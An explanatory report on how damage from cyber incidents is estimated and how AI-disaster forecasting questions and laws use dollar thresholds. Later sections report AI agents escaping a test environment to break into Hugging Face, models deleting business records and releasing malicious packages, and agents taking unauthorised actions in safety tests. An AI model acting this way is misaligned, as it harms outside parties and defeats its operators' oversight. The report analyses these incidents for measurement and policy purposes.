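Such errors don't cancel out, because a victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. A larger sample helps less than one might expect, because few respondents are victims and a few victims have most of the losses. In slides for the same paper, Florêncio and Herley estimated that the 1% of victims with the largest losses accounted for anywhere from 30% of the total in the trade commission's survey to 78% in data from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The commission had only 39 victims for one type of fraud, so the top 1% was less than one person.

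Florêncio and Herley were writing mainly about consumer fraud, and most of the figures for the four outbreaks do not come from random surveys. But NotPetya's known losses were just as concentrated in a few victims. Merck and FedEx account for 56% of the losses on Wired's list, so a sample of victims that left out both would have missed more than half of the money. Those two outliers were genuine and could be confirmed from the companies' accounts, which is not possible with answers to an anonymous survey.

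### Averages and medians

Records of individual incidents avoid some of these problems. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, compared several commercial databases of such records. The average cost of an incident ranged from $394,000 to $19.9 million in the American data and exceeded $40 million in a worldwide database. The medians ranged from about $56,000 to almost $1.9 million.

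The average and median loss can differ widely within one database. In a 2020 analysis of 1,900 incidents, the average was $19.1 million, 97 times the median of $196,000. An insurer covering all 1,900 victims would need the average amount per victim, while the median is closer to what a typical victim lost. CISA judged that the average represented cyber losses poorly because a few extreme cases determined it.

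Estimates also depend on which small incidents the estimator leaves out. *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*, a 2025 KPMG report for the British government, drew on a government survey, published studies and the firm's own database of about 1,500 costs. According to the UK government, KPMG put the average cost of a significant attack on a business, defined as one costing at least £500, at almost £195,000.

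Suppose, for illustration, that 90 attacks cost £100 each and ten cost £10,000 each. The average is £1,090, but a £500 floor excludes the 90 smaller attacks and raises the average to £10,000, about nine times as much. The total falls only from £109,000 to £100,000. Averages from studies with different floors are therefore not comparable, even if the totals are.

CISA found a much wider spread in annual totals for the United States, from under $1 billion to $7.7 trillion. The lowest totals counted only losses that victims had reported to the FBI. The highest was the 95th percentile of a RAND Corporation simulation. The same simulation had a median of $242 billion and a 25th percentile of $27.8 billion, so its 95th percentile was 277 times its 25th. Quoting the $7.7 trillion without its percentile presents a near-worst case as a typical outcome.

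### Losses, defences and criminals' earnings

The figures differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a cost. In 2012, Anderson, Barton and colleagues tried to resolve this in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, written at the request of the UK Ministry of Defence. A 2011 report from Detica, part of the defence company BAE, had estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, including £21 billion in costs to companies, mainly from espionage and stolen trade secrets. Many experts did not believe the estimate.

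Anderson and colleagues divided the cost to society into three parts. Direct losses are those suffered by the victim of a particular crime. Indirect losses are those society suffers because that kind of crime exists, as when people stop trusting online banking. Defence costs are spending on prevention, such as antivirus software and police work. They counted criminals' earnings separately because these are usually much smaller than the harm. One botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Estimates of the cost of spam can therefore differ by a factor of at least 370, depending on which of these sums a writer uses.

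This division would have helped with Code Red by listing most of the 8 million server inspections in Computer Economics' estimate separately as a defence cost.

Researchers define direct and indirect losses differently. Anderson and colleagues count the cleaning of botnet-infected computers as an indirect loss, because the botnet exists to support other crimes. In the terms used for Alder Components, clean-up is a direct loss. Two estimates of "direct losses" from Mirai could therefore differ because only one includes the cost of cleaning the infected devices.

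### Who gains from a high or low figure

Security vendors have the most obvious interest in high figures. CISA observed that vendors often cite national totals to urge spending on cybersecurity without evidence that their own products would reduce the losses.

Governments and police can also benefit when the problem looks large. Levi, a co-author of the 2012 study, wrote that people had come to believe only very high figures would secure funding and powers to override privacy. The UK Cabinet Office commissioned Detica's report, which is consistent with Levi's account, although nobody has shown that Detica inflated the total.

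Victims usually have reasons not to disclose attacks. The Congressional Research Service listed the risks of falling share prices, lost customers, lawsuits and further attacks. It also noted that technical staff hide breaches from their managers to protect their jobs. When the US Census Bureau tested a survey on computer security, fewer than half of the companies replied, despite the Bureau's good record of keeping answers confidential. But an insured victim has a reason to document every loss it can. The same company may therefore publish a narrow figure for investors and send its insurers a much broader one, and both can be accurate.

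Insurers also have reasons to favor both high and low figures. An insurer disputing a claim wants a low figure, but frightening scenarios help to sell policies. The insurance market Lloyd's has published several, including one in which an attack on the American power grid costs $243 billion to about $1 trillion. CISA pointed out that such scenarios are severe by design and don't consider how likely the event is. But insurers also need outside investors to share their risks, and those investors have been reluctant to back cyber insurance because they fear a catastrophe, according to the insurance data company Verisk. That gives insurers a reason to present past outbreaks as manageable.

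When an estimator has a stake in the figure, readers have reason to ask for the inputs, but they can't tell from the stake alone how much to adjust the estimate. A vendor's figure may be twice the true damage, ten times it, or correct.

### One estimate in several places

Repetition can make a single guess look well supported. The $2.6 billion estimate for Code Red, for example, appeared in an academic paper that took it from a Computer Economics press release. This can happen quickly, as with KPMG's research in Britain. KPMG scaled its average up to a national total of £14.7 billion a year, and the UK government published the research in November 2025 with a notice that the findings did not represent its own views.

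In January 2026 a member of parliament asked the science secretary what estimate she had made of the cost of cyberattacks in 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2026) records that a minister answered by citing KPMG's report. *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, from the defence think tank RUSI, attributed the £14.7 billion to research published by the minister's department. A reader could now cite a consultancy, a government department and a think tank for the same calculation.

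Comparing estimates can reveal errors only if the estimates were made independently. If each estimate has a 30% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that three independent estimates are all badly wrong is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If two of them are copies of the third, the chance is still 30%.

Collecting estimates in a database does not make them independent. The Loop, a political science blog, published what its author called the first database of economic losses from cyber catastrophes, meaning events that cost at least $800 million and affected more than one company. The list makes comparison much easier, but its entries have very different origins. *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, a later article in The Loop by the same author, put the loss from attacks on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit at $1 billion, based on private conversations with insurance executives.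 That may well be a good estimate, but someone who takes it from the list cannot check it.

*Cyber Attacks in Perspective* argues that the US government distorted later discussion of NotPetya by calling it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. It estimates that other outbreaks since 1998 cost more and that NotPetya's $11.9 billion is below the average. That ranking is only as reliable as the estimates for the older outbreaks, and such estimates from the early 2000s often relied on models that outsiders could not examine.

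### The case for a rough number

People who make these estimates reasonably reply that someone has to decide how much to spend on security, and a rough number is better than none. Suppose a company can pay $100,000 a year for a defence that would prevent one incident every five years. The defence pays for itself if an incident costs more than $500,000. One set of insurance claims in CISA's review had a median of $1 million for large organisations, so the defence would be worth buying even if the true cost were just over half that.

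*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) sets the cost of a security failure in its budgeting model at $48,000 for smaller businesses and $1 million for large organisations, both medians from CISA's review. For safety-critical systems, it uses about $120 million, the estimated cost of the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack to Britain's National Health Service. These figures are so far apart that doubling or halving any one of them would not change their order.

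Some policy conclusions need even less precision. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* put the 2016 cost at $57 billion to $109 billion. It also argued that companies spend too little on security because part of the harm falls on others. That argument would hold at half or twice the estimated cost. Anderson and colleagues recommended spending less on defences such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. Even if their ratio of 370 for spam were ten times too high, prevention would still have cost 37 times what the criminals earned.

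Florêncio and Herley reject this defence for the surveys they examined. They advise admitting ignorance, because a total that depends on one or two unverified answers could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and no budget has room for an error that large. A rough number is good enough when its likely error is too small to change the decision. CISA took a position in between, declining to use the existing national totals as a baseline for weighing costs against benefits but keeping them as a rough check on estimates built up from individual incidents.

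## What happens when AI questions use dollar thresholds

A forecasting question with a dollar threshold resolves yes or no depending on whether the damage estimate reaches the threshold, so a modest error near the threshold can reverse the answer. A rough estimate may still be good enough for setting a security budget. The risk of a wrong answer depends on how the question defines damage, and existing AI questions define it in very different ways.

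### A $100 million market on loss of control

On Manifold, a play-money prediction market where users write the questions, users can bet on whether an AI loss of control incident will cause more than $100 million in damages in 2026 (*Will there be an AI loss of control incident*). The price was 22% on 19 April 2026 and 25% on 9 May, when 26 people had traded. Both prices predate *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), in which the Institute for Security and Technology reported on incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models.

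The market's description is labelled as AI-generated. The market resolves yes if there is a "credible, documented incident" in which an AI system loses control and directly causes the damage. A system has lost control if it operates in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight, or behaves autonomously in harmful ways. The damages must be quantifiable and directly attributable to that behaviour. They can include financial losses, damage to property or infrastructure, and "economic harm from market disruptions".

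The description lists several sources of evidence but no rule for choosing between them if they disagree: two databases of AI incidents, regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures and credible reports from major news outlets. For Merck's NotPetya losses, the company's financial disclosures gave $260 million in lost sales for 2017, Wired reported $870 million, and the court documents concerned a claim of $1.4 billion. All three figures exceed $100 million. But if the losses had been a tenth as large, the figures would range from $26 million to $140 million, and the answer would depend on which source the resolver chose.

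The phrase "market disruptions" is also ambiguous. As background, the description mentions a chatbot whose single false answer erased $100 billion in shareholder value within hours. That loss is 1,000 times the threshold, and the developers presumably did not intend the false answer, so a literal reader could argue that a similar event should resolve the question yes. But another passage distinguishes hallucinations (false statements that an AI model generates) from "true loss of control", which suggests the question should resolve no.

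The incident must also be publicly documented by 31 December 2026, but it is unclear whether the damage figure must be public by then. If an AI system shut down a port on 10 December, newspapers would report the shutdown within a day, but the port's operator might not publish a loss until its annual results in February.

Manifold's *Will AI impersonation on social media cause a minimum of $50M+* has much stricter rules on evidence. The total includes only direct, realised losses that Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue, publicly attribute to AI impersonation on six named platforms. The market also lists the filings and news outlets that a resolver may use.

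A resolver could check a total of Fortune 500 companies' losses line by line, but it would leave out much of the damage. For NotPetya, the total would be $1.458 billion, based on Wired's figures for Merck, FedEx and Mondelez. It would exclude the $813 million that Wired listed for Saint-Gobain, Maersk and Reckitt, as well as all of Ukraine's losses.

### Questions at $1 billion and above

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires a single event to reach the threshold, so losses from several smaller incidents can't be combined. A "sufficiently advanced" AI model must have caused the event directly through its decisions, actions or output. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths alone reach the threshold. On 30 October 2025 Manifold showed a 25% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.

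The question's author generally excluded stock market swings. A fall in a company's shares because its AI produced an embarrassing statement would not count, nor would a brief crash like the one in 2010, from which prices soon recovered. The author reserved the right to cancel the question if an AI system was more than a tool but less than the leader in, say, a deepfake campaign.

These rules are clearer about which losses count than about who estimates them. The author named no source for the damage figure and set no deadline for it. One of the examples also seems to conflict with the threshold. The author wrote that an AI-led cyberattack would qualify if it caused a significant outage of a widely used service such as Gmail. An AI-led repeat of the Dyn attack seems to fit that example, but the headline figure for Dyn, about $110 million, is about a ninth of $1 billion. The author probably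 meant that the outage would also have to cost at least $1 billion, though a trader could reasonably conclude that the outage alone is enough.

Stock market losses can be far larger than any other kind. A reader of an online comparison of AI disaster questions pointed out that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had moved the technology sector's market value by about $1 trillion when its model went viral, and asked whether that would count. The comparison's author replied that two of the questions did not explicitly exclude it, but that their writers probably meant a catastrophe that AI caused more directly.

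Shares fell because investors decided other companies were worth less, not because DeepSeek's model had malfunctioned. Under the terms of the $100 million prediction market, the fall might well qualify as harm from a market disruption. The question would then resolve no only because it also requires a loss of control.

Metaculus, a site that pools people's forecasts instead of having them trade, has two questions on AI malfunctions. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage. The other question opens with the same words but raises the threshold to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. As of 21 October 2025, Metaculus showed a probability of 80% for the lower threshold, from 141 forecasters, and 40% for the higher one, from 41.

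An event that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one, so the two forecasts imply that if there is an event of the smaller size by 2032, there is a 50% chance of one that kills ten times as many people or costs 200 times as much. That seems high, and the forecast for the larger event was not very stable. It rose from 25% to 40% while the number of forecasters grew only from 36 to 41.

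Both titles specify 2021 dollars, which removes one ambiguity but requires the resolver to adjust for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, a loss in 2031 would have to reach $1.34 billion to equal $1 billion in 2021 dollars. The titles don't specify whether "economic damage" includes lost profits and customers' losses, or who should estimate it.

Forecasts with different dollar thresholds are hard to compare when the questions also differ in which incidents count. The $100 million market stood at 25% for 2026, the same as the $1 billion question for an incident by the end of that year, even though the $100 million threshold is ten times lower. The forecasts were made six months apart by different traders, which may explain part of this. The $100 million market also requires a loss of control, while the $1 billion question can resolve yes if a person tells an AI system to cause a disaster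 and leaves the planning to it.

### The same sums in law and company policy

Lawmakers have chosen similar thresholds. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must arise from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control. Section 22757.16 excludes any loss in the value of equity, so DeepSeek's effect on share prices would not count.

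New York's RAISE Act now has the same thresholds and exclusion. In December 2025 it still referred to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's amendment, *S. 8828*, replaced that wording. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

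Both laws define "property" as tangible or intangible property, so a question that borrowed the statutory wording would leave room to argue about whether lost profit counts. Most of the $300 million that FedEx lost in the first quarter affected by NotPetya was lost revenue. On a narrow reading, little of the $300 million would be damage to property.

The laws are also unlikely to give resolvers a public damage figure. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. California gives them 15 days after discovering an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Reports may therefore be due before anyone has totalled the damage. Cybereason's first total for NotPetya came out in late summer, well over 15 days after the attack. Both states also exempt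 the reports from public-records laws. The public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Two OpenAI frameworks use different dollar thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. A footnote defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or an economic cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident. OpenAI warns there that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according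 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Dividing each sum by the number of deaths paired with it gives the damage treated as equivalent to one death, which differs between questions. The table also includes Manifold's question *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which a user copied from the website of the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The question is how many thousand deaths or billion dollars of damage an AI system will cause within three days.

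| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's question | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Manifold, $1 billion question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
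| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |

Only Manifold's $1 billion question converts deaths into dollars. The other writers may never have meant their death and dollar thresholds to be equivalent, but how a question treats deaths still affects its answer. Suppose an AI system causes an accident that kills 60 people and destroys $600 million of property. On Manifold's question, the deaths add $600 million, which brings the total to $1.2 billion, so the answer is yes. On the lower Metaculus threshold, neither the deaths nor the damage is enough, so the answer is no unless the fine print allows the resolver to combine them. The deaths alone would exceed the Californian threshold.

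### The four outbreaks against two thresholds

None of the four outbreaks involved an AI system, so all of these questions would resolve no regardless of the damage. The table compares only the damage with the thresholds. "Depends on the source" means a resolver could defend either answer using the figures now available.

| Outbreak | Figures a resolver would find | At least $100 million? | At least $1 billion? |
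|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | $100,000 to $10 million (Stoll); at least $97 million (McAfee) | Depends on the source | No |
| Code Red | $2.6 billion (Computer Economics); $0.93 billion with CAIDA's count for 19 July | Yes | Depends on the source |
| Mirai attack on Dyn | Up to $110 million (Dynatrace); "a couple hundred million dollars" (DNS Made Easy); $2.7 million (Sony alone) | Depends on the source | No |
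| NotPetya | $2.27 billion (six companies, Wired); more than $10 billion (White House, reported by Wired) | Yes | Yes |

For the Morris worm, a single newspaper article could support either a yes or a no on whether damage exceeded $100 million. McAfee's calculation in the Los Angeles Times came to at least $97 million, but he also told reporters that the real cost was probably well over $100 million. That article would have counted as evidence in a market whose rules allow credible reports from major outlets. Stoll's survey is better evidence, and the top of his range is a tenth of the threshold, so a careful resolver would answer no.

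Code Red exceeds $100 million even with the lowest combination of count and cost, which gave $157 million. At $1 billion, the answer depends on whether the resolver accepts Computer Economics' total or multiplies its average cost by CAIDA's smaller count. If only single events count, the $2.6 billion total would also have to be divided, because it covers two unrelated worms. Arbor Networks recorded three CodeRedII probes for every Code Red probe, and dividing the total in that ratio would give $1.95 billion for CodeRedII and $650 million for Code Red. Probes are a poor guide to cost, but the published figures don't allow a better split.

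The $110 million Dyn estimate is a guess at the maximum loss, so it passes the $100 million threshold only if the resolver treats that maximum as the actual loss. Manifold's loss-of-control market requires quantifiable damages, and a resolver could reject the estimate because its method is unknown. The alternative is Sony's own figure of $2.7 million, which is far below the threshold.

NotPetya passes both thresholds, but would fall far short of the higher Metaculus one. Even $10 billion is only a twentieth of $200 billion.

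### NotPetya in September 2017

A $1 billion damage question about NotPetya resolves yes only with figures that did not exist in the first months after the attack. Suppose someone had asked in July 2017 whether NotPetya would cause at least $1 billion in damage, with the question to be resolved on 30 September from public reports. The resolver would have found Cybereason's September total of $892.5 million and could have resolved the question no.

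That total still excluded Merck, whose $260 million in lost sales for 2017 would have raised it to $1.15 billion. Waiting two months for Cybereason's $1.2 billion figure would have changed the resolution, and a resolver a year later, with the White House's $10 billion figure, would have had no reason to hesitate.

The September resolution of "no" was wrong if the criteria defined damage as everything NotPetya eventually cost, but correct if they counted only losses reported by 30 September. Either way, anyone who later looked up the question to see how bad NotPetya had been would probably conclude that it cost less than $1 billion.

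Carlini's three-day limit could have an even larger effect. It presumably excludes harms that build up over years, but read literally, it also excludes most of the cost of a sudden attack. FedEx attributed $300 million of lost operating income to NotPetya in the quarter that ended on 31 August, 65 days after the outbreak began. If the loss had built up evenly, only about $14 million would have fallen in the first three days.

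### How often an estimate crosses the threshold by mistake

Even with all the reports in, a resolver can reach the wrong answer because the estimates themselves are wrong. A simple model gives a sense of how often this could happen. It is an illustration, and its inputs do not come from any real AI incident:

P(yes) = Φ((log₁₀ x − log₁₀ T) / s)

Here x is the true loss, T is the threshold and s is the spread of estimates in powers of ten. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve), converts the distance between the loss and the threshold into a probability. Under the model's assumptions, an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

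Suppose the true loss is $300 million, the threshold is $1 billion and the spread is 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of estimates within a factor of 3.2 of the true loss. The base-10 logarithms of the loss and the threshold are 8.477 and 9, so the loss is 0.523 below the threshold on this scale. Dividing −0.523 by the spread gives about −1.05. A resolver who relies on one estimate therefore has a Φ(−1.05), or about 15%, chance of resolving yes, although the true loss is less than a third of the threshold.

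A question is more likely to resolve yes if any credible estimate is enough, as the wording of Manifold's $100 million market seems to allow. If three independent estimates each have a 15% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%.

| True loss | Chance of yes with one estimate | Chance of yes if any of three is enough |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2% | 7% |
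| $300 million | 15% | 38% |
| $500 million | 27% | 62% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 88% |
| $2 billion | 73% | 98% |

If a question resolves "yes" when any of three estimates reaches the $1 billion threshold, this almost eliminates wrong "no" resolutions. For a true loss of $2 billion, the chance of a wrong "no" falls from 27% to 2%. But the rule also produces many more wrong "yes" resolutions when the true loss is below $1 billion.

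The results depend heavily on the spread, s. If s is 1, so that estimates are commonly wrong by a factor of ten, the chance of yes for the $300 million loss rises from 15% to 30% with one estimate and from 38% to 66% with three. The 38% assumes the three estimates are independent. If all three come from one figure, the chance stays at 15%, and if they share only some of their data, it would usually fall between 15% and 38%.

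### What this does to a forecast

A forecaster who wants a good score has to predict how the question will resolve, which can differ from what the actual damage implies. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI incident that causes $3 billion in actual damage, a 20% chance of one that causes $300 million, and a 75% chance of no incident. Her probability of at least $1 billion in actual damage is 5%.

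With a spread of 0.5, the $3 billion incident has an 83% chance of a yes from one estimate and more than 99% if any of three is enough. Her forecast should therefore be:

- one estimate: 0.05 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 7%
- any of three estimates: 0.05 × 0.995 + 0.20 × 0.38 = 13%

Her beliefs about AI are the same in both cases, but the looser rule almost doubles her forecast. Under that rule, about 60% of the probability she gives to yes comes from the $300 million incident. Someone who read her 13% as the chance of a billion-dollar disaster would overstate that chance by a factor of about 2.5. The 25% on Manifold's loss-of-control market is ambiguous in the same way, because traders had to guess both what AI systems would do and how the market's creator would treat a disputed total.

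Forecasters' scores can also be misleading. Suppose the $300 million incident has happened, and two forecasters both know its true cost. One gives a 2% chance of a yes because the loss is well below the threshold. The other gives 38% because they know the resolver will accept any of three estimates. If the question resolves no, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.14. If it resolves yes, they are 0.96 and 0.38. With a 38% chance of a yes, the first forecaster's expected score is 0.37 and the second's is 0.24, which is better, even though they agreed on how much damage the AI system had done.

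## Whether money lost measures control lost

With exact damage estimates, the $100 million market on loss of control would have a reliable answer. But a "no" could still mean either that no AI system escaped control or that one did and caused less than $100 million in damage.

A "no" is stronger evidence against a loss of control when more such events would exceed the damage threshold. If there is a 50% chance of a loss of control in a given year, and a 5% chance that one would cost more than $100 million, the question has a 97.5% chance of resolving no. After a "no", the chance that a loss of control took place is 0.475/0.975, or 49%, almost unchanged from 50%. If 90% of such events cost that much, a "no" would lower the chance from 50% to 9%.

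### Control in the four outbreaks

Morris lost control of his worm, which copied itself far more often than he intended. According to the Second Circuit's decision, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The attackers who hit Dyn kept control of their botnet. The attack also harmed companies they were not targeting, because those companies relied on Dyn.

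NotPetya is harder to classify. Its makers had no evident way to recall it once it reached Merck and Maersk. It also hit Russian companies such as Rosneft, which suggests that they did not plan all of its spread. But Craig Williams, a researcher at Cisco, told Greenberg that the international damage was deliberate and meant to punish companies for having offices in Ukraine. If he was right, much of the $10 billion in damage was intended.

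Code Red's author also gave up control of the worm by releasing it. Nobody has publicly identified that person, so there is no way to compare what the worm did with what its author wanted.

| Outbreak | Did its makers lose control? | Headline damage figure |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Code Red | Unknown | $2.6 billion |
| Mirai attack on Dyn | No | About $110 million |
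| NotPetya | Disputed | $10 billion |

The Morris worm is the clearest loss of control among the four cases, but it has the lowest damage figure. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Morris's mistake would have cost much more on the internet of 2017. That difference is part of the problem with using damage to measure loss of control, because the cost depended on what people had connected to the network as well as on how badly he had misjudged his program.

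### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves. Some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, exposed a limited amount of private data and copied private test data into a public dataset, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or the availability of any service.

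Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. OpenAI could hardly have stopped its agents promptly, because it did not know what they were doing.

Many observers have treated this as a loss of control. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the agents had escaped OpenAI's control. According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference that OpenAI had also lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure.

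The attack also counts as a control incident under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The document defines a control incident as one in which highly capable agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. The definition does not require a minimum cost.

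ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not applied its usual restrictions on high-risk hacking during the test. Even if that puts OpenAI at fault, a human mistake does not rule out a control incident under the US definition. The agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

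### What the attack cost

The best available dollar figure covers only OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that they had used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by the processors that run AI models) to search more than 7 billion logs. Three infrastructure experts gave Forlini (2026) estimates of $4 million to $15 million for this computing time, and she considered roughly $7 million a safe bet (*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*).

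The computing cost OpenAI itself an estimated $1.33 to $5 an hour, depending on whether it used older or newer chips. An outside customer would have paid far more, since OpenAI reportedly earns a 70% margin on computing. If that means costs are 30% of the price, the same work would have sold for $13 million to $50 million.

Forlini added that OpenAI might not have spent anything extra, because it could have taken the computing from its research budget. One of OpenAI's engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The loss would then be the delay to other work, as with the salaried technicians who removed Code Red, and $7 million is only a rough guide to the value of that loss.

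Hugging Face does not appear to have published its own costs. Even if OpenAI's investigation cost $15 million, the remaining losses would have to exceed $85 million for the attack to pass a $100 million threshold. Hugging Face has about 200 employees. At $100 an hour each, a 40-hour week of their time would cost $800,000, so the whole company would have to work on the response for just over two years to reach $85 million. OpenAI had also found four other services that its agents had breached, and it spent more on the investigation after August. But with no reported interruption of service, a total above $100 million seems unlikely.

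A figure of exactly $100 million does appear in coverage of the attack, but as a request for help with future security rather than an estimate of what Hugging Face had lost. On 25 July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for that much computing power. He wanted it for cyber defence work across the Hugging Face community, according to Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*. At the price implied by Forlini's $7 million, it would buy about 43 million GPU hours, 14 times as many as OpenAI had used on its investigation.

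When Constantin (2026) reported the request two days later in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, OpenAI had not agreed to it. In early August, Delangue said that the companies were having good talks and that he did not want to sue, according to the Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). A resolver could easily mistake its headline, which translates as "Hugging Face demanded $100 million from OpenAI after AI attack incident", for news of a compensation claim. The $100 million alone would not meet the market's threshold, which is more than $100 million, but adding the cost of the investigation would bring the total to at least $104 million and produce a wrong "yes".

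A lawsuit is unlikely to produce a better estimate of the attack's cost soon. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack, asking the court to bar the company from accessing computers without authorisation. It did not seek damages, so it could win without anyone having to prove what the attack cost. Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

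An insurance claim might eventually produce a loss figure, as Merck's did for NotPetya. The law firm Stewarts wrote in *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026) that a victim's cyber policy could cover incident response, data restoration and business interruption. No such claim by Hugging Face appears to be public. The Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims in the millions of dollars over rogue agents, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*AI頻失控 保險賠償風險增*).

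Specialist insurers give a much larger figure, putting the biggest AI companies' potential legal liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That figure is for liabilities the companies may face as AI use spreads, and current lawsuits include claims over chatbots and copyright. Like Delangue's request, the estimate does not measure what rogue agents have cost.

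### Counting slower research or lost company value

The answer for Hugging Face could change if "damage" included the research OpenAI put off. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research, or about $27 million a day. If it slows down by a tenth to improve its security, it puts off about $2.7 million of work a day, and the total passes $100 million after 37 days.

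Some of that work is only delayed, like the purchases that shoppers made after the Dyn attack ended. The laboratory also gets better security in return, so Anderson and colleagues would probably count part of the sum as a defence cost. Counting slower research is also perverse, because a company that responded to a loss of control by stopping work for a month would push the damage over the threshold, while one that carried on as before would keep it low.

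Counting lost company value could raise the total even faster. In September 2026 Nvidia announced a deal to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). A 0.8% fall in that value exceeds $100 million. As with Oracle's purchase of Dyn, there is no price from just before the attack to show whether the attack caused such a fall. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the attack to affect the initial price. An analyst who blamed the attack for lowering that price even slightly could estimate a loss far above the threshold.

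SB 53 and Manifold's $1 billion question would generally exclude such a loss, but the wording of the $100 million market could be read either way.

### Costs of the other incidents

Few of the other agent incidents disclosed in 2026 have a stated cost. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes one that does, drawing on a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An accounting agent at a financial company made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour, running up about $50,000 in charges. The agent also disrupted live transactions, but the $50,000 apparently covers only the charges for those requests.

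That agent was expensive, but its case may not even count as a loss of control in the sense the US agencies use. The company had given it access to the billing databases and, according to Churchill, had never told it where to stop.

Other incidents involved clearer breaches but had no published cost. One of Anthropic's models downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records there, and another released a malicious software package that outside systems installed, according to Hindustan Times. In July tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, and the investigators found no harm from them. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but its maintainer refused the code, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. If the maintainer had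 accepted it, the damage could have been large, but the agent would have been no more out of control.

| Incident | Published sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: OpenAI's investigation | $4 million to $15 million | Estimated computing, possibly diverted from research |
| Hugging Face: request to OpenAI | $100 million | Computing for future defence work |
| Hugging Face: its own clean-up | None found | |
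| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Cloud charges |
| Anthropic's models, several incidents | None found | |
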